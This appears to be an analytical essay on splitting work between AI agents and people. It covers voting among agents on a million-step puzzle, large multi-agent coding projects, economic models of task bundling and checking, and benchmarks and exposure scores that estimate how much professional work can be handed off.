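Programming jobs are hard to divide because agents keep making decisions that affect other pieces. If somebody has settled all those decisions beforehand, even an extreme division can work. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed this with the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with *D* disks takes at least 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575.

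Earlier tests had found that leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number of disks rose. A small chance of error at each move is enough to cause this. An agent that gets each move right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making 100 moves without a mistake and practically no chance of making a million moves without one.

Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, gives each agent a single move. Several agents answer the same question independently, and the system accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other. It also throws out answers with signs of confusion, such as the wrong format. If each agent is right with probability *p*, and the wrong answers all agree with one another, the chance that the vote picks the right move is

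$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

With *p* = 0.99, the chance of completing all the moves without an error is about 34% with a lead of three votes and about 99% with a lead of four. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models.

Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If each agent is right 40% of the time and otherwise chooses the same wrong move, requiring the winner to lead by four votes lowers the chance of a correct result to 16%. The agents' errors must also be largely independent, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that every copy of the model makes.

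The puzzle is fully sequential, yet it divides far better than the crafting in PlanCraft. Each MAKER agent receives the current position of the disks, which is all it needs to choose the next move. In Yuan and colleagues' terms, the job is a chain in which every link is a bridge. A single agent with a full record would reread about 550 billion earlier steps in total, while the agents in the chain read about a million disk positions, multiplied by the number of votes per step. So sequential work can be divided if a short summary can pass on everything the next worker needs.

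Meyerson and colleagues took the definition of a step as given and describe finding good divisions as an open question. They also acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can solve the puzzle. In *InfiAgent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that the method depends on boundaries fixed in advance, which limits its use in scientific research, where nobody knows the structure of the task at the start. Moving one disk is a perfect example of a bounded subtask, but very little valuable work comes with such complete instructions.

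Writing those instructions can be most of the job. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) studied a program that edits three-dimensional scenes in response to written requests. At first, a language model had to work out which objects a request referred to, which operation to use and what values to give it. The smallest of nine models identified the right objects in 5% of the test cases. When an ordinary program did this part instead by looking up labels, the smallest model's score rose to 91%, the same as nearly all the others.

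This worked because a person had already labelled every object. When Gowda asked the models to name unlabelled parts, the scores still ranged from 67% to 100%, and the strongest models did best. The test had only 88 cases and came from the system's designer, but it illustrates a drawback well: dividing work so that a weak model can do it may require somebody else to do the hard part first.

### Compilers, browsers and translations

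The largest projects by teams of agents are much bigger than any of these benchmarks, and they are mostly programming, which did badly in the comparisons above. They succeeded partly because someone else had already defined the correct result.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes having 16 Claude agents write a compiler for the programming language C. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor. No person took an active part while the agents worked. *Link* (sahilds1, 2026) reports that the compiler could also build several large database programs, but it had faults that Carlini could not get the agents to fix.

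Carlini himself worked on the tests, the feedback and the environment in which the agents shared their code. Many C programs already exist, so an agent can often check whether its change was right by compiling one of them. Each failing test is then a separate job, just as each dial on Simon's safe can be solved separately because it clicks at the correct setting.

Compiling Linux was harder to split among agents, because every agent hit the same bug and tried to fix it. Carlini dealt with this by having GCC, an established compiler, build most of the files, so that different agents could look for bugs in different remaining files. This division was possible because a working compiler already existed, and a product with no existing equivalent would have no such reference to check against.

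Cursor, which makes programming tools, ran hundreds of agents at once on single projects. It first let them coordinate as equals, but according to ZenML this failed because agents avoided risky work and delayed one another by locking shared files. Cursor then gave the agents separate roles. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes planners and sub-planners that created tasks, workers that carried them out, and a judge that decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete.

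Cursor's post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that this team wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week, with few conflicts between workers. Other teams worked on a copy of Excel and a Windows 7 emulator. Another spent more than three weeks moving part of Cursor's product from one programming framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. These figures come from a company that sells coding agents, and they measure activity rather than how well the resulting software works.

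All of these projects imitate or translate something that already exists. A worker building one function of a spreadsheet can check Excel to find out what it should do, instead of asking the other workers. Jarred Sumner's July 2026 port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, had the same advantage in a stronger form because the existing code served as the specification. The compiler engineer Chris Lattner reviewed Carlini's compiler and, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*, concluded that rewriting and translating code are becoming natural work for AI, while design and stewardship are becoming more important.

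These projects are less encouraging for people who want to keep the top-level goal for themselves. A person chose each project, but in Cursor's system, AI planners with access to the whole job divided it into bounded subtasks for the workers, and an AI judge decided when to stop. Ju's orchestrator also had access to the whole job.

### Do stronger models need less division?

If splitting work mainly makes up for the weaknesses of a single agent, it should help less as models improve. Some evidence supports this. In Gowda's experiment, moving the fixed parts into an ordinary program raised the smallest model's overall score from 27% to 85%, but the strongest model's only from 89% to 90%. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, SAIGE beat a single agent on everyday tasks by 18 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and by 12 with GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored higher than DeepSeek as a single agent. Kim and colleagues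 cite an earlier study by Gao and colleagues, which found that teams helped less as the underlying models improved.

These gaps may shrink partly because scores can't exceed 100%. A model that already scores 89% has little to gain from any method, so researchers would need harder tasks to see whether dividing the work helps it. Teams of agents still seem useful on very large jobs. Cursor first tried to build its browser with one agent, but the task overwhelmed it, according to Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*.

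Stronger models can also make better teams. *Building a c compiler with a team of parallel claudes* (skybrian, 2026) quotes Carlini as writing that earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that could pass large sets of tests, and he needed Opus 4.6 to get one that could build Linux. Cursor found that newer models were much better at following instructions and staying focused over long periods. Fortune (2026) gives this improvement as one reason large teams now work when earlier ones did not.

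So as agents improve, the job size at which splitting work starts to help probably grows. A job that once needed ten agents may soon need one, and people will use the ten for something much larger, giving each agent a bigger piece. A 100-hour project split into one-hour pieces has 100 points at which somebody could review a result before the next piece begins. With 20-hour pieces, it has five, though each result would take a person longer to review.

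A larger piece of work can still be a bounded subtask. "Write a compiler that passes these tests" has a stated output and a stopping point, even though it takes thousands of sessions. But such a task leaves many more decisions to the agent, such as how to divide the work and which problems to put off. It also gives the agent more reason to gain access, computing power or other agents' help, which weakens one of the main arguments for bounded tasks.

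People could keep subtasks small even when a model no longer needs them to be. On Terminal Bench, doing so with the generic team methods would have lowered scores by between four and nine points, and the loss would be larger if single agents improved faster than teams. A developer who cares only about the result would have no reason to accept that loss.

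## Hand-offs and checking: why jobs resist being split into tasks

Employers have rarely divided work as finely as they could. A nurse gives injections, comforts relatives and fills in charts, although three specialists might each do one of those tasks better. Economists have several explanations for why jobs combine tasks in this way, and these explanations help show which parts of a job an AI system could take over separately.

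### What it costs to change hands

Adam Smith thought the size of the market limited specialisation, since a village can't keep a full-time porter busy. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that the cost of coordinating specialists often sets a tighter limit. Each further split lets people get better at a narrower job, but it adds people whose work has to fit together. Specialisation stops when the next split would cost more in coordination than it gains in skill.

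Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, turn a trade-off of this kind into a formula. They assume that a job's wage rises with the skills it requires, and that the employer pays that wage for all of the worker's time, including time spent on easy tasks. If the tasks in a job need skills *c* and take times *t*, and passing the work to the next person takes time *h*, the job costs

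$$\Big(\sum c\Big)\Big(\sum t+h\Big)$$

For example, a professor who wipes the board is paid a professor's wage for a simple chore. A cleaner would cost less per minute, but the professor would have to stop the lecture to find one and explain what to wipe.

In a numerical example, three tasks are done in sequence. They need skills of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 units of time, respectively. A hand-off takes 3 units of time after task 1 and 0.5 after task 2.

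| Who does what | Cost if hand-offs take no time | Cost with hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Three workers, one task each | 9 | 18.5 |
| One worker for tasks 1 and 2, another for task 3 | 16 | 18 |
| One worker for task 1, another for tasks 2 and 3 | 15 | 24 |
| One worker for everything | 30 | 30 |

Complete specialisation is cheapest if hand-offs take no time. When hand-offs do take time, keeping tasks 1 and 2 together is slightly cheaper, because the most highly paid worker would otherwise spend three units of time explaining the work. The two arrangements with two workers have one hand-off each but cost 18 and 24, so the cost depends on where the job is split as well as how many times. Demirer and colleagues expect hand-offs to take little time at natural breaks in the work, such as a finished design or a signed-off specification. These breaks resemble Baldwin's thin crossing points.

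The formula suggests that employers have less reason to give narrow jobs to AI systems than to people. A person who can do two skilled tasks costs more than a person who can do one, but a general-purpose language model can often do both at the same price. An employer might still save money by using a weaker model for easy tasks, or get better results by keeping each agent's record short. But the formula's main saving from specialisation, which comes from not paying for unused skills, mostly disappears, while the cost of hand-offs remains. So people who want AI systems to have narrow jobs can't rely on wages to keep those jobs narrow.

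AI can also change how hard it is for people to coordinate. An agent that summarises what one worker has done makes it easier for another to take over. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that AI which only reduces the loss of context can change how tasks are grouped into jobs without automating any of them. Shared budgets, which Ju's separate agents failed to manage, may also become easier to handle. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, describe an experiment in which an agent estimated how much each step of a project would improve with more money, and an ordinary algorithm then divided the budget. This preserved more of the project's quality than letting an agent divide the money itself, especially when the budget was tight.

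### When the qualities of the steps multiply

Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) concerns work in which one bad step can ruin the rest. He took the name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his model, the quality of the result is the product of the qualities of the steps:

$$Q=q_1\times q_2\times\dots\times q_n$$

If the qualities of the steps multiply, ten steps at 0.95 each give a result of 0.60. If one of them drops to 0.5, the result falls to 0.32, a loss of almost half. In fruit picking, the pickers' harvests add up instead, so if one of ten pickers drops from 0.95 of a full row to 0.5, the total falls by less than 5%.

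In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas thinks most real production is closer to the first case, and gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat. He presents this as plausible but doesn't measure it. Many jobs probably lie in between, since a report with a weak appendix is still worth something.

Because the steps multiply, the value of improving one depends on how well the others are done. Raising the weak step from 0.5 back to 0.95 adds 0.28 to the result when the other nine steps are at 0.95, but only 0.06 when they are at 0.8. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) explains that better performance in some tasks therefore tends to raise the economic value of the remaining tasks.

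In the model of *The O ring theory*, dividing a job among more workers makes each worker less likely to make a mistake, because each does a smaller share of the tasks, but more workers could make one. If each worker's chance of spoiling the product never falls below some minimum, however small their share, a large enough group will almost certainly spoil it. MAKER avoided this by having agents vote on each move.

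*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's model to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose a worker spends two hours on each of five tasks and reaches a quality of 0.8 on each. The qualities multiply, so the result is 0.33. If a machine then does one task at a quality of 0.7, the worker has 2.5 hours for each of the other four and reaches 0.9 on each. The result rises to 0.46, even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did.

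An employer who compared worker and machine one task at a time would have rejected that machine. The employer could also make the opposite mistake and adopt a machine that is useless by itself. If the remaining tasks improve only when the worker has a whole morning free, saving half an hour doesn't help, and the employer gains only by automating several tasks at once. Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks they keep now determine the value of a better product. They conclude that when tasks depend on one another in this way, adding up automation risk task by task overstates how many workers AI will displace.

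This gives people a reason to hand over some subtasks even to a mediocre AI system, but the gain depends on how they use the time saved. If they spend all of it checking the AI's work, the other four tasks stay at 0.8 and the result falls to 0.29.

### One check at the end of a run

Checking is central to Demirer, Horton and colleagues' model, in which production is a series of steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step by hand, or an AI system can do it and a person can check the result. An AI system can also do several consecutive steps, after which a person checks only the last one. For instance, a data scientist might define a business question and let an AI system fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report. The data scientist would then check the draft and present the findings.

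Suppose an AI system does five steps of a longer job. One check at the end covers all five if they are adjacent, but a person has to check five results if human steps separate them. However, a longer run is more likely to contain a mistake, and in the model the system then starts the run again. The table shows the average number of checks, assuming that mistakes in different steps are independent.

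| Chance that AI gets a step right | Chance that a run of five succeeds | Average checks, steps adjacent | Average checks, steps scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 12.9 | 8.3 |

A single check at the end saves time if the AI system gets each step right more than about 67% of the time. Below that, checking every step is better, because the system would otherwise have to keep repeating the whole run.

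The saving can be large enough to justify giving AI a step that, on its own, would take less human time if a person did it. In one of the paper's examples, this is true of the first two of three steps, and AI has only a 30% chance of getting the second one right. Assigning each step to whichever option takes less human time uses 35.4 units in total, while letting AI do all three uses 15.6. The AI run succeeds only about one time in four, but a check takes just four units, so even four attempts take less human time than doing the first two steps by hand.

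The order of the steps therefore affects how much AI an employer uses. In another of the paper's examples, two steps suit AI fairly well and two don't. If the two kinds alternate, a person does all four steps, at a cost of 28. Placing the two that suit AI next to each other lets AI do both with one check, which lowers the cost to about 24.

These results depend heavily on what a check involves. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking the end of a run takes no longer than checking its last step alone. They say the argument still works with a longer check, as long as each added step lengthens it by less than the step would take separately. This condition may not hold for a report based on data the reader has never seen. In the five-step example at 0.9, one final check saves about 70% of the checking time. If that check takes three times as long as an ordinary one, the saving is only about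 9%.

The model also assumes that the check catches every mistake. If each step has a 0.9 chance of success and the final check misses half of the faulty runs, about a quarter of the results a person accepts will be faulty. Ought's film-review judges and the tests of the agents' version of *make* showed that checks can miss faults in practice.

Under the paper's assumptions, small improvements in AI can have little effect until they make it worthwhile to run more steps together. In an example with two steps, the employer uses no AI until its quality reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cost then falls from 14 to 10.3 as quality rises to about 0.92. At that point it becomes cheaper to run both steps together, and the last small improvement, to 1, reduces the cost to 4.

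Reviewing each subtask before the next one starts becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable, because an employer could save more by removing these intermediate checks. The employer may also hand over to AI some steps that people do better. In the model, the removed checks have no value because the final check catches every fault. In practice, their value depends on how many faults the final check misses and whether a person needs to stop the work before it does any harm.

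### Where people use AI now

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on two collections of work steps. One was O\*NET, an American government database of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. It does not list the tasks in order, so they asked a language model to order them. The other, from the American Productivity & Quality Center, contained 13,482 steps in 525 groups of business processes, in the order that practitioners had recorded. To see which tasks people use AI for, they relied on Anthropic's classification of millions of conversations with its Claude models.

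Tasks that people did with AI tended to be next to one another. The average run of these tasks was 1.45 tasks long in O\*NET and 1.16 steps long in the business processes, both longer than in random arrangements. A task was about 11 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task immediately before or after it did. The difference fell to between four and six points when the researchers compared tasks within the same group of occupations or the same type of activity. In these comparisons, tasks two places away made no clear difference.

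The evidence on scattered steps is mixed. In the business processes, a one-standard-deviation increase in scattering went with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done with AI. The researchers found no clear effect in O\*NET, but they think the language model's guesses about the order may have hidden one. The business-process result has a weakness too, because the researchers estimated AI use by matching each step to the most similar O\*NET task. Only 4% of the steps counted as done with AI.

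These are associations, and they test only part of the model. The data show that people bring neighbouring tasks to Claude, but not whether anyone checked the result of one task before starting the next. The average run was 1.45 tasks long, so most runs contained a single task. The tests support the idea that a task's neighbours matter, but they don't show that employers are already removing the checks between steps.

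### Strong and weak bundles

Removing one task from a job can change what the rest is worth. *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) describes Autor and Thompson's comparison of accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Both once spent much of their time on arithmetic, making tables and looking for discrepancies, until computers took over this work. Wages then rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson attribute this to the accounting clerks losing the easier part of their work, while the inventory clerks lost the part that had required expertise.

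Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, ask how much it costs to take a task out of a job. In their model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help a person with one of them or do that task alone while the person does the other. In a *weak bundle*, separating the tasks costs little, so AI takes one over and the person's job becomes narrower. This reduces the demand for workers if customers don't buy much more when the product becomes cheaper. In a *strong bundle*, separating the tasks costs too much, so AI improves the person's work and the person keeps the whole job and a share of its income.

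Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, summarising a talk that discussed this work, lists three things that can hold a bundle together:

- **Actions that have to happen together.** An interpreter listens and speaks at the same time, so nobody else could take over the listening.
- **Knowledge that carries over.** A teacher who marks essays learns what the class has misunderstood and can explain it in the next lesson.
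- **Results that people can only measure jointly.** If one person plans a garden, another plants it and it dies, the owner may not be able to tell whose fault it was.

The summary's example of a strong bundle is radiology. Radiologists read scans, but they also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide difficult cases. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace them, but radiology is now among the best-paid medical specialties and is hiring at record levels. This fits the theory, though growing demand for scans or rules about who may interpret them could also have protected the job.

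A bounded subtask can still belong to a strong bundle. An AI system could mark 30 essays without knowing anything about the school, but the teacher would then know less about the class. A good summary of common mistakes might replace some of that knowledge, but a list of marks wouldn't. To judge whether the hand-over is worthwhile, the school has to consider its effect on lessons as well as the quality of the marking.

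Gans points out that a strong bundle can preserve the top job while eliminating a less expert role that used to perform the automated task. For example, if a lawyer's assistant drafts contracts and the lawyer revises them, AI could take over the drafting without changing the lawyer's responsibilities.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Software development gives some idea of how far gains on single tasks reach the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from exactly a year earlier, because developers who seemed not to use AI in the same period as the adopters might have been using it privately.

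The tools were autocomplete, agents that edit code while the developer watches, and agents that work alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

| Stage of the work | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
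| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. With autocomplete alone, lines of code rose by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%.

The researchers explain this as a series of bottlenecks. At each stage, somebody has to combine the output of the previous stage with more effort, such as reviewing the code or deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, *σ*, of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. If the effort stays fixed, even an unlimited supply from the previous stage can multiply a stage's output by at most

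$$(1-\theta)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

where *θ* is the percentage by which output initially rises when the supply rises by 1%. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the supply of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an infinite supply raises it by only 26%. But the researchers estimated *σ* from the same shrinking gains that it is meant to explain. A low value describes the pattern well, without proving that human review causes it.

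Part of the gap arises because the figures cover different tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. The 30% therefore covers only the other two kinds of tool, which together raised commits by 140%. Comparing 30% with 140% is fairer than comparing it with 180%, but the gap is still large.

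The two figures also cover different groups of developers. The estimate for releases includes only people who had released something in the 11 weeks before they adopted the tool. For Claude Code, that was 2,800 people, compared with 17,346 in the estimate for commits. Less active developers gained more from AI, so if people who regularly release software are more active than average, their commits may also have risen by less than 140%.

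Counting commits and releases doesn't measure how much useful work they contain. An agent might save its changes more often than a person, or write more code for the same feature. A team that releases a new version every month may keep to that schedule even if each version contains twice as much. Large projects may also take longer to finish than the roughly 30 weeks the study followed. The study covered only public projects, so companies' internal software could show a different pattern.

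Some bottlenecks may be tasks that AI can't yet do well. Demirer told Eastwood that this is why people still have to step in for certain technical and mechanical tasks. A better AI system could remove such a bottleneck without changing how the stages depend on one another. If the bottleneck is a person deciding whether a change suits the product, better code would make the decision easier, but a person would still have to make it.

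The researchers also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge, but total use of new apps during the apps' first three months has not risen in any of the four. A larger share of new apps now fails to reach a modest audience. This counts against the idea that developers are putting their extra effort into much better products. Many of the new apps may be poor, as the O-ring model would predict if developers write code faster without working out what users want. Users may also be slow to discover good new apps, which would have nothing to do with how anyone divided the programming. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

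## How much valuable work can be separated

Anyone who plans to keep the top-level goal and delegate the rest needs to know how much of the work can be separated. A piece of work is separable if a worker can do it from a written brief and the requester can accept the result without reopening other work. For example, translating a menu is separable, but creating a new one is not if approving it means renegotiating with suppliers.

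The separable share of work also depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a solicitor spends nine hours a week on nine standard forms, billed at $50 an hour, and 31 hours on one negotiation, billed at $200 an hour. If only the forms are separable, they make up 90% of her tasks, 23% of her hours and 7% of her fees. Economists might prefer to measure value added, the value a firm's work adds to the materials and services it buys, and that could give a fourth answer.

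No study appears to measure this share directly in any of these units. The best-known figures on AI and work measure other things, though some are similar enough to be mistaken for this share.

### How 80% becomes 40%

The most common substitute for measuring how much valuable work can be separated is a count of the tasks AI can do. Suppose the editor of a weekly local newsletter has ten tasks, each taking four hours. AI can do eight of them, but it can't interview people or choose the stories. Four of the eight have little to do with those two: chasing invoices, updating the mailing list, archiving old issues and answering delivery complaints. The other four are headlines, captions, summaries and page layout. These depend on which stories the editor chooses, but they can also affect that choice, because a page that overruns may force the editor to drop a story, which changes the layout again.

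Counting the tasks AI can do gives 80% of the editor's job, but the editor can hand off only 40% of it. The share that can be handed off depends on the kind of links between tasks as well as their number.

| How the eight tasks relate to the two that AI can't do | Share the editor can hand out |
|---|---|
| No links | 80% |
| Four need a finished result from the two, but never affect them | 80%, once the two are done |
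| Four have reciprocal links with the two | 40% |
| All eight have reciprocal links with the two | 0% |

A simple formula shows how quickly scattered links reduce the share. Let *s* be the share of tasks AI can do and *m* the number of tasks it can't do. If each AI-capable task has a chance *r* of a reciprocal link with each of those *m* tasks, the expected separable share is

$$s(1-r)^m$$

With *s* = 0.8, *m* = 2 and *r* = 0.3, the separable share is 39%. In a job of 20 tasks, four of which AI can't do, *s* is still 0.8, but the separable share is only 19%. The formula assumes that links between tasks are independent of each other. If they cluster around a few tasks, as Simon would expect, more of the job is separable.

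A count can also be wrong in the other direction, because AI can't do some separable tasks. Interviewing might be one of them if the editor could send another reporter with a list of questions. If AI learned to choose stories and interview people, an AI system could do the six linked tasks as one piece. The editor could then delegate the whole job, but that largest piece would contain most of the decisions that define the newsletter.

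### What exposure scores count

The most widely used counts come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023). Eloundou and co-authors judged a task in the O\*NET database to be "exposed" if a tool built on a large language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for it without lowering the quality. They found that 80% of American workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half of them exposed. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang et al., 2026) reviews what has happened to these scores since.

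Those two numbers are consistent with the average worker having anywhere from about 16% of tasks exposed, if every worker were at the bottom of their band, to about 52%, if everyone were at the top. The ratings are also unstable. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Yin and co-authors that applied the same rules with three newer AI models as raters and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6.

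Even a stable exposure score would not measure separability, because it counts work that people do with a tool together with work that they could hand off. A doctor who corrects an AI draft of a referral letter may finish in half the time, so the task counts as exposed, but she still has to know the patient.

Eloundou and co-authors were unsure whether occupations can be broken down entirely into tasks, and wrote that their analysis would largely fail if the breakdown misrepresents how people do most of the work. The models that Yin and co-authors used as raters disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical tasks. Lund and colleagues take this as a sign that task lists work worst for jobs that depend on judgement and relationships. That is plausible, but the models may also have disagreed because they had less information about such jobs.

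Exposed tasks may be easier to separate than the average task. According to *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), earlier studies often associate exposure with tasks that have explicit steps, parts that people can direct AI to do, and output that people can check against clear rules. The same studies report that AI can do few tasks from start to finish but can help with many. A task can therefore have separable parts and still need a person to coordinate them.

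The order of tasks also matters, so Demirer and colleagues warn that the share of exposed steps can be misleading when steps depend on one another.

### Asking whether a task depends on others

Some researchers do classify tasks by their connection to other work. *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2025) draws on 23 earlier studies to sort job tasks in three ways, including by whether a person does the task alone or with others.

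This is closer to the right question, but working with people is different from depending on their work. An opinion poll interviewer talks to people all day, yet each interview can go to a different interviewer. A translator who works alone on one volume of a trilogy still has to use the same names and terms as the translators of the other two. Counting solitary tasks would include the translator's work and leave out the interviewer's, even though the interviews are easier to separate.

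*AI and jobs* (2025) comes closer still, with a rubric that includes a question about whether a task has critical dependencies, where one failed element makes the whole task fail. The review uses the rubric to grade the tasks in other people's experiments, so it doesn't estimate the share of such tasks in the economy. The rubric also has three other questions, about knowledge, goals and resources, and a task counts as complex only if at least three of the four answers are yes, so a task with many critical dependencies can still count as simple.

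Workers might know better than outside raters which tasks they could hand over. In a study by Shao and co-authors, described by Lund and colleagues, 1,500 workers took part in a review of 844 tasks in 104 occupations and said how much human involvement they wanted in each task. But people may want to keep a task they enjoy even if it would be easy to hand over, or be glad to lose one that is hard to separate. Their answers are therefore useful for deciding what AI should do, but only indirect evidence of which tasks can be separated from a job.

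### Tests that begin with a brief

Another approach is to test AI systems on samples of professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP.

*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) explains how the benchmark works. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. Each task takes a professional about seven hours on average. One task is to prepare a quote for a customer of a medical equipment maker, using a spreadsheet of prices. Other experts then compare the AI system's result with a professional's. By February 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%.

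Somebody had already picked out each GDPval task, collected the files and written the instructions, so a score of 74% doesn't mean that AI could take over 74% of the work in these occupations. If half of an occupation's hours could be prepared this way, that score would cover 37% of the hours, or about 7% if only a tenth could. GDPval doesn't measure what the real share is. Its experts probably also favoured tasks that were easy to write up, since a task that depends on an earlier discussion with a colleague makes a poor test question.

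Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when the task came with more context. In an office, someone has to do the work of supplying that context, and a score for the finished task doesn't include that work.

OpenAI created GDPval and sells some of the models it tests, so outside checks of the scores would be useful. Even if every score were exactly right, GDPval would have a larger problem as a measure of separability. Brand and Burnham point out that each task is a single, fixed request, with no questions along the way and no company policies or strategy to consider. They expect high scores to mean that professionals will spend more time planning, delegating and checking, but that whole professions are still some way from being automated.

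### How untidy real work is

Company workers rarely receive only the files they need. APEX-Agents, another benchmark that Brand and Burnham examine, is designed to reproduce this. Its 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law place the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished projects and files about other clients.

The best score on APEX-Agents in February 2026 was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval, even though APEX-Agents tasks take experts only about two hours. The untidy files may not explain the whole 44-point difference. APEX-Agents also adjusted its tasks to make them hard for AI models, gave the agents no web access and marked answers against a list of required facts, any of which could have lowered the scores.

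To isolate the effect of untidiness, researchers have to keep the task the same and change only its surroundings. τ²-bench, a customer service test, does this for one kind of dependence by having an agent either solve a customer's problem alone or guide the customer through some of the steps. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) reports that success drops substantially when the agent has to guide the customer. Barres also led the work on τ²-bench.

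Barres and colleagues distinguish a task's technical difficulty from its organisational difficulty. In their example, a personnel officer has to work out employees' service dates after two companies merge. The calculation is trivial, but it depends on information from a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, some of which may be contradictory. An engineering problem with a complete specification can be extremely hard and still be separable.

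They then checked 522 prominent AI benchmarks for six organisational conditions: links between tasks, scattered information, limits on authority, timing, conflicting interests and changing circumstances. Only 118 benchmarks (23%) claimed to include any of them. Nineteen (4%) claimed to include links between tasks, and only two of those 19 placed the agent among colleagues in an organisation. GDPval included none of the six.

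The 4% is a share of benchmarks, so it doesn't estimate how much work is interdependent. An AI model classified the benchmarks from their papers, which may not mention everything the tasks contain. Two of the four researchers work for Mercor, which makes APEX-Agents and may gain if buyers want more realistic tests. Still, the count explains why good benchmark scores reveal so little about separability, because most benchmarks fix a task's surroundings before the test begins. This is slowly changing, since 33% of the benchmarks from 2026 claimed at least one of the six conditions, compared with one of the 49 from before 2023.

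Organisational difficulty doesn't always prevent separation, and three of Barres and colleagues' examples show the range. A nurse can give a routine dose of medicine only after a doctor has ordered it and a pharmacist has checked it. Giving the dose depends on those steps but they don't depend on it, so it becomes a self-contained job once both are finished. When a lawyer drafts a contract while negotiating it, the drafting never becomes self-contained, because each round of talks changes the draft. The service dates example falls in between. Anyone can do the sum once somebody has collected the documents and decided which to trust, but those earlier steps are nearly all the work.

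### What people buy from freelancers

The freelance market offers better evidence, because its clients have already separated the work and paid for it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 whole projects, mostly from freelancers on the hiring website Upwork. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, web games and data dashboards. The freelancers reported a median of 11.5 hours and $200 per project, and a mean of 28.9 hours and $633.

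An AI system receives the brief and the input files, and human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its result as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best system passed on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, the best result was 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave 16.1% for Fable 5, but that figure covered only 218 of the projects.

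Freelancers completed all of these projects, usually for a client and outside the client's organisation, so nearly all of the projects are separable. The low score reflects how well AI systems can do them, not how separable they are. At launch, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI systems' results, missing parts in 36% and damaged files in 18%. These are mainly faults of skill, and the sixfold rise in nine months shows how quickly skill can change on the same projects.

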